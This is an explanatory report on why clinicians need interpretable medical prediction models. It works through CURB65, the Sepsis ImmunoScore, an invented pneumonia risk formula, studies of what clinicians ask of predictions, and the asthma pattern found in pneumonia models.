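# Why clinicians need to question predictive models: how patient covariates change a prediction, and what would change it

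## What does it mean to interpret a medical prediction?

A clinical predictive model is a formula or program that turns measurements of a patient into an estimated probability of an outcome. A diagnostic model estimates the probability that the patient already has a condition, while a prognostic model estimates the probability of a future event, such as death within 30 days. Doctors have used such models for decades, including the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease, FRAX for osteoporotic fractures and EuroSCORE II for heart surgery. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out how researchers should report these models and notes that thousands of new ones appear every year. Covid-19 alone prompted at least 731 studies of predictive models in the first 12 months of the pandemic.

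A model's covariates are the measured properties that go into it, such as age, blood pressure, a laboratory value or a past diagnosis. They are called features in machine learning, and predictors, inputs or independent variables in other fields. In a hospital database, each patient is typically a row and each covariate a column.

Predicted probabilities can inform decisions about admission, intensive care, treatment and discharge. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and found that 70% used AI tools to predict inpatients' clinical course or risks, 59% to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up, and 41% to recommend treatments.

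### CURB65 and the Sepsis ImmunoScore

Some of these models fit on an index card. CURB65, a score for adults who arrive in hospital with pneumonia, gives one point for each of five findings: confusion, raised blood urea nitrogen (over 7 mmol/litre), a breathing rate of 30 or more per minute, low blood pressure, and an age of 65 or over. In its September 2025 pneumonia guideline, NICE, which writes clinical guidance for the health service in England, puts the risk of death at under 3% for 0 or 1 point, 3% to 15% for 2 points, and over 15% for 3 or more.

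The guideline bases its recommendations on these bands. Doctors should consider discharge home at 0 or 1 point. At 2 points the options range from a "virtual ward", which provides care at home, to a hospital bed. At 3 or more the guideline recommends inpatient care, with referral to critical care where appropriate. The severity band also affects which antibiotic to choose. NICE tells doctors to combine the score with clinical judgement, because other illnesses or a pregnancy can affect it. Doctors can do this fairly easily because they can see which five things the score counts and which it leaves out.

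The Sepsis ImmunoScore is a test for sepsis, a dangerous reaction of the body to infection, and the US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in 2024. According to *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026), a clinician orders it much like a blood test. The model takes up to 22 covariates, including blood urea nitrogen and age, and returns a probability of sepsis and one of four risk categories. It is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, each a branching series of cut-offs. Nobody can work that out by hand at the bedside, so the results display also shows which measurements most influenced the patient's score.

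The added complexity seems to improve prediction. In the 6,027 patients whom Watson and colleagues studied, the ImmunoScore ranked a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it 82% of the time, compared with 72% for SOFA, a conventional score of organ failure. The lead authors work for the company that makes the test, and they did not compare it with other machine-learning tools for sepsis, so it remains uncertain how much better a forest predicts than simpler models.

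### An invented model and two patients

CURB65 is too coarse to show how a covariate shifts a probability, and a random forest is too tangled. An invented model does the job better. Imagine a hospital that estimates the risk of death for patients with pneumonia like this:

log-odds of death = −6.8 + 0.05 × age + 0.03 × BUN − 0.8 if the patient has asthma

Blood urea nitrogen (BUN) measures a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, here in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The hospital admits every patient whose risk is 10% or more and sends the rest home. The minus sign on asthma is deliberate. It should look odd, but researchers once found the same pattern in real pneumonia records.

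The left-hand side is the log-odds of death, a scale many risk models use because a weighted sum can be any number, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. If p is the probability of death, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. This hospital's admission threshold is a risk of 10%, which corresponds to odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of about −2.2. The probability for log-odds L is p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)), where e is about 2.718.

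Patient A is 70 years old, has a BUN of 40 and has asthma. Patient B is also 70, has a BUN of 60 and does not have asthma.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −6.8 | −6.8 |
| Age | 0.05 × 70 = +3.5 | 0.05 × 70 = +3.5 |
| BUN | 0.03 × 40 = +1.2 | 0.03 × 60 = +1.8 |
| Asthma | −0.8 | 0 |
| Log-odds of death | −2.9 | −1.5 |
| Risk of death | 1/(1 + e^2.9) = 5.2% | 1/(1 + e^1.5) = 18.2% |
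| Decision | sent home | admitted |

The two patients' predictions differ by 1.4 in log-odds. The asthma term accounts for 0.8 of that difference, and BUN, a measure of kidney function, accounts for 0.6.

CURB65 might not separate these patients. Both are well above its cut-off of 7 mmol/litre (about 20 mg/dL), both are over 65, and the score doesn't include asthma. If neither has confusion, fast breathing or low blood pressure, each gets 2 points and falls in the same band of 3% to 15%.

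The same step in log-odds changes risk by different amounts depending on where the patient starts. A rise from −5 to −4 increases a patient's risk from 0.7% to 1.8%, while a rise from 0 to 1 increases it from 50% to 73%. So although each extra mg/dL of BUN adds 0.03 to every patient's log-odds, the number of percentage points it adds to their risk varies. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) makes the related point that a model of this type has three outputs (log-odds, a probability and a yes-or-no decision), and that an explanation of one need not agree with an explanation of another. For Patient A, these outputs are −2.9, 5.2% and "home".

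Patient A's 5.2% risk of death describes the group of patients with the same prediction, although Patient A will either die or not. Alkan, Sivangi and colleagues (2025) give the usual reading in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*: if a model predicts a 15% risk of death, about 15 in every 100 patients with that prediction should die. Statisticians call the agreement between predicted and observed risk calibration. *Unremarkable AI* (2019), a study of decision support for surgeons and other clinicians considering an implant operation, reports that they asked whether the numbers were predictions or historical facts and found the idea of a personalised prediction hard to grasp.

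### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

The invented model and CURB65 are both interpretable because their structure shows how each covariate enters the prediction. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes such models as constrained in form. For example, a designer might allow only a handful of covariates, or force the predicted risk to rise whenever a particular covariate rises. Interpretability comes in degrees, and Rudin doubts that any single definition will fit every field. It depends partly on how much people can hold in mind at once, which is about seven items by her estimate. Nobody could take in a weighted sum of 200 laboratory values, even though it would have the same structure as the invented model.

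A random forest can't be read this way. Collins and colleagues point out that many machine-learning models have no simple equation to print, and that sometimes even the list of covariates they use is unclear. Newer designs are even harder to interpret. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) catalogues 45 "tabular foundation models", most of them neural networks that learn general patterns from large collections of data before a hospital applies them to its own patients.

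For models like these, researchers use post hoc explanation, in which a second method explains the model's behaviour afterwards without making the model itself readable. The second method may be a simpler model that imitates the original's outputs, or a procedure that varies the inputs and records how the prediction changes. *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research* (Caterson, Lewin and Williamson, 2024) reviewed 76 studies that applied post hoc explanations to models of patient records. Of these, 63 used SHAP, which gives each covariate a share of the individual prediction. The ImmunoScore's developers also used SHAP.

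An explanation can be global or local, whether someone reads it off the model or computes it afterwards. A global explanation describes the model across all patients, while a local one explains a single patient's prediction. For the invented model, "each extra mg/dL of BUN adds 0.03 to the log-odds" is global, and "Patient A's BUN added 1.2 to a sum that came to −2.9" is local. We can get the local statement from the global one by filling in the patient's values. This doesn't work for a random forest, where the effect of BUN may depend on age, blood pressure and many other covariates. A covariate that matters greatly across all patients may therefore hardly matter for a particular patient.

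Whether an explanation should cover one prediction (local) or the whole model (global) depends on who needs it. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, contrast a doctor who must diagnose a single patient with an engineer who checks whether an image classifier discriminates by race. A hospital committee choosing a model is more like the engineer, because it needs to know how the model behaves across patients. Stiglic, Kocbek and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare*, saw research moving from global towards local explanation, which suits a clinician treating one patient but gives the committee less information.

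### The claim and its three tests

This report examines the claim that, when the stakes are high, clinicians must be able to see how each covariate alters a prediction and which changes would lead to a different one. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) argues forcefully for the first half of this claim. It calls interpretability the "cornerstone" of machine learning in medicine because it lets clinicians see what drives a patient's risk and check the model against medical knowledge. A model that nobody can inspect may rely on spurious correlations that become apparent only through errors in practice.

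Clinicians in *Unremarkable AI* wanted to know which factors were dominant, and wanted causal links for individual cases. Researchers have paid much less attention to what would change a prediction than to how patient covariates affect it. Of the 76 studies that Caterson and colleagues reviewed, one used an explanation that showed what changes would lead to a different prediction.

Few people would deny that an explanation sometimes helps clinicians. Saying that they must have one is a stronger claim, because it means that a model without an explanation should stay out of high-stakes care even if it predicts better than the alternatives. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, rejects that kind of demand. Stiglic and colleagues quote his argument that policymakers should not insist that people understand exactly how an algorithm works, since people cannot explain how they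 do most things either.

Whether the demand is reasonable depends a good deal on what explanations provide. We can test whether an explanation is true of the model, whether it is true of the patient, and whether it is useful to the clinician. These tests resemble a scheme by Murdoch and colleagues, who ask whether an interpretation captures what the model has learned, whether the model fits the data, and whether the result gives a particular audience insight.

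An explanation read directly from the invented model's coefficients must be true of the model, because the coefficients are the model. A post hoc explanation can be false. Rudin argues that it must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly could replace it. She adds that an explanation can reach the same predictions as the model from different covariates, so matching predictions are not enough to make it accurate. Suppose a second method described the invented model with the rule "patients with an inhaler prescription are at lower risk". That rule could track the predictions rather well, because many people with asthma have inhalers, but it would be false of the model, which never receives prescriptions as input.

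An explanation can describe the model accurately without being true of the patient. "Asthma took 0.8 off Patient A's log-odds" is an exact statement about the formula, but finding out whether asthma protects anyone from dying of pneumonia requires evidence about patients and their hospital care. Murdoch and colleagues note that most machine learning describes relationships that need not be causal. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) shows that the choice between explaining the model and explaining the data affects even the calculation. One variant of the Shapley method, on which SHAP is based, worked better for applicants who wanted to change a model's prediction about them. Another recovered more of the true factors in a search for causes in biological data when researchers paired it with a sparse model, which keeps few covariates. Some of the clinicians in *Unremarkable AI*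 felt that the screen should not show predictions without causal factors behind them.

Usefulness is the hardest of the three to establish without testing people. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) sorts the possible evidence into three grades. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with experts doing their actual work, human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that lay people can do, and functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal stand-in, such as the number of rules in a model, with no people involved. The last takes little effort but provides little evidence about how useful an explanation would be on a ward. For Patient A, we would need an experiment with doctors to learn whether seeing the −0.8 beside "asthma" would make them hesitate before sending the patient home.

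## What do clinicians ask of a prediction?

A doctor who sees "5.2%, send home" next to Patient A's name might want to know how the model got that number, why it isn't higher, whether another blood test would change it, or whether to believe it. A list of covariates with weights answers only some of these questions. Many researchers therefore treat an explanation as an answer to a question, and start by collecting the questions.

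*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) describes and builds on work by Lim and Dey, who crowdsourced questions about context-aware applications, which are programs that respond to things like the user's location. Lim and Dey sorted the questions into types. Some were about a system's inputs and outputs, how certain it is, and how far the user can control it. The rest were about its reasoning, such as how it works, why it did one thing and not another, and what it would do if the circumstances were different.

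### Why this and not that?

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. Miller calls the thing that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. People often leave the foil unsaid, although the right answer depends on it. In one of his examples, Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot. That explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot is a reason to do either.

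Miller takes a classification from Van Bouwel and Weber that includes three kinds of contrast, and a doctor could ask for any of them about Patient A:

- **Between two outcomes for one patient.** Why is Patient A's risk below the 10% threshold rather than above it? Asthma makes the difference. Without the asthma term the log-odds would be −2.1 and the risk 10.9%, so the hospital would admit the patient.
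- **Between two patients.** Why does the hospital send Patient A home but admit Patient B? The answer now includes BUN as well as asthma, because Patient B's BUN is 20 mg/dL higher.
- **Between two times.** Why is Patient A's risk 5.2% today if it was 3.9% yesterday? If BUN rose from 30 to 40 overnight, that is the whole answer. Asthma has nothing to do with it, since the patient had asthma on both days.

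Age isn't the answer to any of these questions, but it would come first in a list of covariates ranked by the size of their contribution, because it added the most to Patient A's log-odds (3.5).

Not everyone accepts that all explanations are contrastive. Van Bouwel and Weber think people also ask plain questions out of curiosity, with no alternative in mind, and ask contrastive ones when something surprises them. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports the philosopher Ruben's objection that traditional theories of explanation can handle contrasts. It still recommends contrastive explanations for AI because it is easier to explain one case than a whole model. The dispute matters less on a ward, where a doctor is most likely to question a prediction she didn't expect.

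Miller also found that statistical relationships are unsatisfying explanations unless they come with a cause. A doctor who learns from the hospital's records that patients with asthma died less often will probably want to know why.

### Nine kinds of question

Liao, Gruen and Miller (a different Miller) wanted to connect the questions people ask with the methods that could answer them. They grouped the methods by the form of explanation a user would see, then worked out which questions each group could address. They kept "how", "why", "why not" and "what if" from Lim and Dey, and added two more questions because methods for answering them already existed. These were "how to be that" (which changes, usually the smallest, would produce a different prediction) and "how to still be this" (how much could change without altering the prediction). They also included three categories about the system's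 input, output and performance, for a total of nine.

The table puts each question in the words of a doctor treating Patient A. The methods for the last six rows come from Liao and colleagues. The first three rows need documentation or performance measures, and their methods follow a later guide, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021).

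| Question | What a doctor might ask about Patient A | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Which patients did the hospital build this model from? | Documentation of the training data |
| Output | What does 5.2% mean, and how should I use it? | Documentation of the model's scope and intended use |
| Performance | How reliable is it for 70-year-olds with asthma? | Accuracy measures, or the uncertainty of this prediction |
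| How | How does the model weigh age, BUN and asthma in general? | Global feature importance, or a simple tree or set of rules that approximates the model |
| Why | Why is this patient's risk 5.2%? | Local feature importance, rules that fit this patient, or similar patients with the same prediction |
| Why not | Why isn't it 10% or more? | The covariates that would change the prediction, or a similar patient with a different one |
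| What if | What if BUN rises to 60? | A method that varies a covariate and shows how the prediction moves |
| How to be that | What would have to change for the model to recommend admission? | The covariates that would change the prediction, or a similar patient with a different one |
| How to still be this | How high could BUN go before the decision changed? | Local rules, or a method that varies a covariate |

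We can answer the last six questions for the invented model with a few lines of arithmetic. If Patient A's BUN were 60, the risk would be 9.1%, and the patient would still go home. A BUN of 64 would be high enough for admission.

A more complicated model may need a different method for each question. Of the nine questions in Liao, Gruen and Miller's scheme, local feature importance methods such as SHAP and LIME answer only "why". SHAP is the most common method in the health-record studies that Caterson and colleagues reviewed, so much of the medical research has addressed only that question.

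### What designers heard from users

Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM to find out which questions come up in practice. Each participant listed the questions that users ask about an AI product, then went through cards with questions from the bank and, if there was time, sorted them by priority. The researchers coded 607 relevant passages from about 1,000 minutes of recordings and found 170 user questions. The bank covered 124 of them. Of the other 46, the researchers set aside 22 that did not apply to AI products generally. The rest included questions about how a system changes over time, what its terms mean and how other people have experienced it.

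"Why" often ranked near the top, and users of every product asked it. But the card for "what if", "how to be that" and "how to still be this" did not rank high, and the informants mentioned only 3 user questions of these kinds. Hardly any users seem to have asked which changes would lead to a different prediction, which weakens the case that clinicians must be able to see them.

The researchers' explanation is that few commercial products offered such answers, and that people's demands can change once they know what is available. Their informants saw uses for what-if questions when prompted by the cards. One thought that supply chain managers could try out different scenarios and see the effect on cost. The researchers' explanation is a plausible reason why evidence of demand might be missing, but it doesn't show that the demand exists.

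An informant who was dissatisfied with LIME provides a better clue. She could learn from it that a pair of trousers wouldn't sell because it was "boot cut", but she wanted to know "would it be different if it was a skinny cut?" Liao and colleagues discuss her question under "why" and "why not", although it is plainly a what-if question. If people ask "what if" after an unsatisfying answer to "why", a count of the questions they list at the start may underestimate how much they want what-if answers. A doctor who saw −0.8 beside "asthma" might well ask what the risk would be without asthma.

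Three of the questions shared a card, so the ranking also can't show how "how to be that" would have ranked alone. More importantly, the researchers interviewed designers from a single company and no end users, so any doctors' views in the study are second-hand. One designer of a clinical decision-support tool said that doctors dislike a system that merely presents its rationale and need help with "everything that happens around that decision".

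### What clinicians asked for themselves

For the 2021 study by Liao and colleagues, a team at the same company interviewed nine doctors and research nurses while working with a hospital on a model to predict events such as unplanned admissions. The team asked what they would want such a system to answer and collected 54 questions. All nine participants asked "why", six asked "how to be that", five asked about the training data and four asked about performance. On performance, they wanted to know which patients the model might get wrong, and none of them asked for a standard accuracy measure.

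So "how to be that" went from near the bottom to second place. The interviews probably contributed to this, because participants had already discussed how they prevent unplanned admissions, and prevention means changing what happens. The ranking also depends on how the researchers coded the questions. One participant asked whether she could make "some kind of adjustment or accommodation" in a patient's care. The researchers counted this as a how-to-be-that question, but she was asking how to help the patient, and a change that lowers the predicted risk won't necessarily lower the real one.

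The team's first version of the screen listed the covariates whose change would most reduce the predicted risk, and by how much. The list included past emergency visits and mood disorders, and offered no advice on how to change anything. One participant had said that suggestions must be plausible and affordable, and had ruled out "calling everyone born in July". The engineers then stopped the algorithm from proposing covariates that nobody can change. The team also linked some of the remaining ones to possible actions, such as a pneumonia vaccine or a stop-smoking programme.

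*Informing clinical assessment by contextualizing post-hoc explanations of risk prediction models* (2023), a study of type 2 diabetes, also proposes adding information from outside the model to explanations of its predictions, in this case authoritative medical knowledge that clinicians use in their reasoning.

Clinicians in acute care have less time to question a prediction. For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians from the intensive care unit and emergency department of a children's hospital in Toronto. They asked the intensive care clinicians to imagine an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest they had not suspected, and the emergency clinicians to imagine a high-risk score for a patient who looked generally well.

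The clinicians saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which covariates had driven the prediction so that they could compare it with their own judgement. They also wanted to know how certain the prediction was and, in intensive care, what had changed in the patient. They could accept an inaccurate model if they understood why it was inaccurate, for example because it lacked part of the patient's history.

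Tonekaboni and colleagues conclude that an explanation should help a clinician decide what to do next, such as checking on the patient or ordering a test. Even an important covariate like age may not be worth showing if the possible next steps are the same at every age. They also say that counterfactual explanations, which show what would change a prediction, are uninformative and overload clinicians in intensive care when there is very little time to act. The interview questions in their appendix cover confidence, influential measurements and similar patients, but not counterfactuals, so it is unclear whether this view of them came from the clinicians or the researchers.

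### A sepsis score that clinicians ignored

*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with five physicians and a nurse who had used the sepsis score in Epic, a hospital records system. All six ignored the score. They complained of false alarms and didn't know what to do next when the score was high. An emergency physician said that it came three to four hours after the doctors' own diagnoses.

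Epic did offer an explanation, a percentage for each covariate's contribution, but it was so deep in the interface that only one of the six knew about it. She also said that a more accurate model wouldn't change anything, because clinicians were already looking for more explanation. The percentages don't seem to have satisfied her. She wanted help knowing which tests to order and when.

The researchers built a prototype, SepsisLab, to provide that help. It predicts the patient's risk of sepsis over the next four hours and recommends the missing lab tests that would reduce the model's uncertainty most. For each missing test, the program samples 500 possible results, calculates how uncertain the prediction would be with each, and takes the average. A clinician can select a test, such as lactate, and see how the predicted risk and its range might change before anyone draws blood.

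Clinicians may ask how a covariate that hasn't been measured yet would change a prediction. Suppose Patient A has not had a BUN test. A BUN of 10 would put the risk at 2.2% and a BUN of 80 would put it at 15.4%, so the result could determine whether the patient goes home. For a 30-year-old with asthma, even a BUN of 80 would give a risk of only 2.4%, so the result couldn't change a decision based on the model. A doctor can act on this information by ordering the test, unlike information about what the risk would be if the patient were younger.

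Zhang and colleagues tested the recommendations on past hospital records. With no laboratory results, their model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 79% of the time. This rose to 90% with all the results, and to 89% with only the 9.6% of results that the program selected. The same six clinicians then tried the prototype on ten patients' records. All of them liked the test recommendations, and two said the what-if display helped them understand the model. Two wanted it to show the effects of treatments as well, while another warned against giving too much information at once.

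This is the most direct evidence that clinicians welcome what-if answers once they have seen them, as Liao, Gruen and Miller expected. But the evidence is limited, because the researchers had designed the prototype around the complaints of the people who judged it, each session lasted about half an hour, and nobody measured whether the display led to better choices of test.

### When explanations disagree

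Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports how seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care reacted to such differences. They saw examples from a tool that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead, with explanations from two methods that each listed three main factors. For one patient, the first method ranked the vital sign that had triggered the alarm highest, but the second method left it out. For the other patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

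The disagreements did not worry the participants much, as long as the alert itself was accurate. Twelve of the 14 said that explanations should prompt them to review the patient, and that they would weigh the explanations with everything else they knew. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior doctor pointed out that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion.

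That attitude is sensible when the alarm is correct, as it always was in these scenarios. A false explanation does little harm if the doctor goes to the bedside and finds a patient who really is getting worse. But the participants never saw a wrong prediction with a convincing explanation. The danger in that case is over-reliance, where a clinician accepts the model's incorrect output.

Twelve participants said or implied that they trust a tool more when it agrees with their own thinking, and one preferred the second method in an example because it fitted "my ground truth". This is worrying because an explanation can match a doctor's thinking without being true of the model. If one method attributed Patient A's low risk to a moderate BUN and another attributed it to asthma, many doctors would find the BUN explanation more sensible, even though the asthma explanation would be correct.

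Participants in Rahman's study also thought explanations mattered more in complicated cases and for junior staff, and less for routine decisions. Rahman concludes that explanations help establish trust in a new tool but become less important as clinicians see how well it performs.

### The model's reasons or help with the decision?

Clinicians seem to want information about both the model and the patient, although they often ask for both with the same word, "why". In the 2021 study by Liao and colleagues, some participants asked "why" to learn about the patient or choose a next step. Others were deciding whether the patient needed more of their time, or whether the prediction was reliable. Only the question of reliability is mainly about the model. For the other purposes, a doctor needs information about the patient, and the model's reasons are useful only so far as they provide it.

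The popularity of "why" is therefore hard to interpret as a demand to see inside the model. It is also hard to generalise from the four studies of clinicians, which interviewed only 39 in total. Those in Toronto already knew about machine-learning tools, and both Zhang's team and Rahman's recruited partly through colleagues or collaborators. All four studies recorded what clinicians said they wanted, which may differ from what would help them.

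Showing the model's own reasons is most useful when a clinician disagrees with the prediction. A senior emergency doctor told Tonekaboni and colleagues that staff would be "nervous" if a model departed from the clinical protocol and they didn't know why. Rahman suggests that senior clinicians may look at explanations mainly when the output differs from what they expected. A doctor who would have admitted Patient A, who is 70 and has a BUN of 40, would disagree with the model. A recommendation for another test wouldn't tell her that the model had subtracted 0.8 for asthma, or that its prediction would have matched her judgment without that term.

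## What can go wrong when nobody sees how a covariate is used?

The −0.8 for asthma in the invented model has a real precedent. In the mid-1990s, a project across several institutions compared machine-learning methods for predicting which patients with pneumonia would die. The researchers hoped to run a clinical trial in which hospitals would admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. This would save money and be safer for low-risk patients, who can catch other infections on a ward. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes why the project rejected its most accurate models.

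Those models were neural networks. On one of the project's datasets they reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum like the invented model. AUC measures how often a model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, and is the same kind of measure as the Sepsis ImmunoScore's 82%. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The neural networks ranked about 9 more of every 100 such pairs correctly than logistic regression did, which is a big improvement.

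The project also tried a method that produced readable rules. It was less accurate than the neural networks, but one of its rules linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using the rule to decide whom to admit would have been dangerous, because patients with asthma would have been sent home without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

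A model can make this mistake and still have a high AUC. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and had received the same care, so a model that lowers the predicted risk for patients with asthma ranks the test patients better, and has a higher AUC, than a model that doesn't.

The neural networks had almost certainly picked up the same pattern, and the researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma covariate. But they worried about what else the networks might have learned. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home. The project instead used a logistic regression model, which had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

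The researchers rejected the networks because they couldn't rule out a second dangerous pattern, though nobody had shown that the networks contained one. This meant giving up some accuracy, but how much depended on the data. On the project's other dataset, the networks beat logistic regression by only about 0.02.

### How a generalized additive model works

Caruana and colleagues went back to that second dataset to see whether a model could be as accurate as the networks and still be readable. They used a generalized additive model, or GAM, which has this form:

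g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 if not, so its expected value, E[y], is the probability of death. The function g converts that probability to log-odds. β₀ is a starting value, x₁ to xₖ are the covariates, and each function f turns one covariate into an amount to add to or subtract from the log-odds.

Logistic regression is the special case of a GAM in which every f is a straight line. In the invented model, the function for age is 0.05 × age, so ten more years add 0.5 to the log-odds whether the patient is 25 or 85. A GAM fits the shape of each function to the data, so the function for age could be flat until 50 and steep after 66. One coefficient can't describe that shape, so you plot it as a curve, with the covariate on the horizontal axis and its contribution to the log-odds on the vertical axis. To predict a patient's risk, you read a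 value off each curve, add the values to β₀, and convert the total to a probability.

Several methods can fit the curves. Caruana and colleagues built each one from many small decision trees that use a single covariate, each tree correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. They repeated this on 100 resampled versions of the data and averaged the results, which also gave them error bars. They then shifted every curve so it averaged zero over the training patients. A value above zero therefore means higher risk than average, and deleting a curve leaves the average prediction roughly unchanged.

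A sum of separate curves has a limitation. If cancer adds 0.5, it adds 0.5 at every age. To allow for exceptions, the researchers added terms for pairs of covariates:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each pair term is a surface, drawn as a heat map. The program fits the single curves first, then ranks all pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain, and keeps the best few. In the pneumonia data, one of these pairs was age and cancer. Risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it was highest for the youngest. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a popular version of this kind of model, built from boosted trees with optional pair terms.

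The dataset had 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and 46 covariates. The final model had one curve for each covariate and included 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of covariates. Its AUC on patients it had not been trained on was 0.857, compared with 0.854 for the GAM without pairs, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these records, so the readable model roughly matched them.

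### What the curves showed

The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk of death. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease also lowered it, two similar patterns that the original project had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since patients with these conditions may get more care and get it earlier, but they say this needs investigating before anyone removes the terms.

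Other curves reflected how the hospitals had recorded their data. Most patients had a BUN of 0, which is impossible in a living person. The 0 meant that nobody had measured BUN or that staff had assumed it was normal. The model predicted a lower risk for these patients, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. That works only as long as doctors keep ordering the test the same way. If a hospital started testing everyone, the 0s would disappear, and the model would lose the information they gave about the doctor's impression.

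The curve for heart rate was high at both ends and flat between 40 and 120, a range in which no patient had a recorded heart rate. Staff had treated all heart rates in that range as normal, and 91% of patients were recorded as 0. If a new hospital entered an actual heart rate of 80, it would be giving the model a value that did not appear in its training data.

The curve for age was flat up to 50, climbed quickly from 66 and levelled off around 90, with small jumps at 67 and 86. The researchers wondered whether the first jump was related to retirement and changes in health insurance, and whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but they couldn't tell. A jump might also be noise, or the effect of another covariate correlated with age.

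### What editing can and cannot settle

The model adds its terms together, so someone can change one without changing the others. Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer for this purpose. The user selects part of a curve and flattens it, smooths it or forces it to keep rising. The program immediately recalculates the model's accuracy and shows which kinds of patients the edit affects. The team, which included a physician, used it on the same pneumonia model. They deleted the effect of asthma, smoothed a sudden rise between ages 86 and 87, and removed a drop after age 100 that gave centenarians about the same predicted risk as people 30 years younger. The last edit reduced accuracy by 0.0004 and mostly affected women, because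 more women live that long.

The program makes it easy to change the asthma term but can't say what the new value should be. Wang and colleagues call their choice of zero conservative, and accept that a positive value might be right. Caruana and colleagues say outright that people with asthma are at much higher risk if they stay out of hospital. The choice can decide who gets a bed. Take a 60-year-old with asthma and a BUN of 40 in the invented model:

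| Asthma term | Log-odds | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 (as learned) | −3.4 | 3.2% | sent home |
| 0 (deleted) | −2.6 | 6.9% | sent home |
| +0.8 (reversed) | −1.8 | 14.2% | admitted |

The records can't settle it, because they contain few patients with asthma who went without intensive care. That takes a causal analysis.

Deleting the asthma term may not remove the pattern either. The pneumonia records also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are more common in people with asthma. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a covariate and retraining changes the other curves. If a hospital dropped asthma and retrained the model, the new model could easily assign some of the −0.8 to wheezing.

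Some edits are decisions about which errors to prefer. Wang and colleagues also worked on a model of sepsis in children, in which the predicted risk fell at very low blood pressures. Few children had such low readings, and many of those readings were probably measurement errors. The physician raised the predicted risk there anyway, preferring a false alarm to a missed case of sepsis. Wang and colleagues note that prostate cancer screening would call for the opposite preference, since false alarms do more harm there.

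Even people who agree on what a curve means may disagree on what to do about it. When seven data scientists tried the program on a model of loan repayment, five thought that a rise at one end of a curve made sense. Two of the five flattened it anyway, one left it unchanged, and another didn't want to change it without asking a finance expert. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Wang and colleagues share this concern, and concede that although their program keeps a history of every edit, it can't stop someone from making a model worse.

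### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues from cases like this one that, for high-stakes decisions, people should build models they can read instead of trying to explain opaque ones after the fact. The risk that an explanation is false is only one of her reasons.

A doctor often knows things the model doesn't, and has to combine that knowledge with the model's prediction. Suppose Patient A's "asthma" was a childhood diagnosis that nobody ever confirmed. A doctor who can see that asthma contributed −0.8 knows roughly how far to correct the prediction. If she sees only "5.2%", she can't tell whether the model has already allowed for asthma, or in which direction.

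Rudin also argues that the accuracy of black boxes is overrated. When the data are a table of meaningful covariates and someone has prepared them properly, she says, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. A readable model helps with that preparation because it exposes problems like the missing heart rates. She adds that for many problems, a great many different models have nearly the same accuracy, and it would be surprising if none of them were readable.

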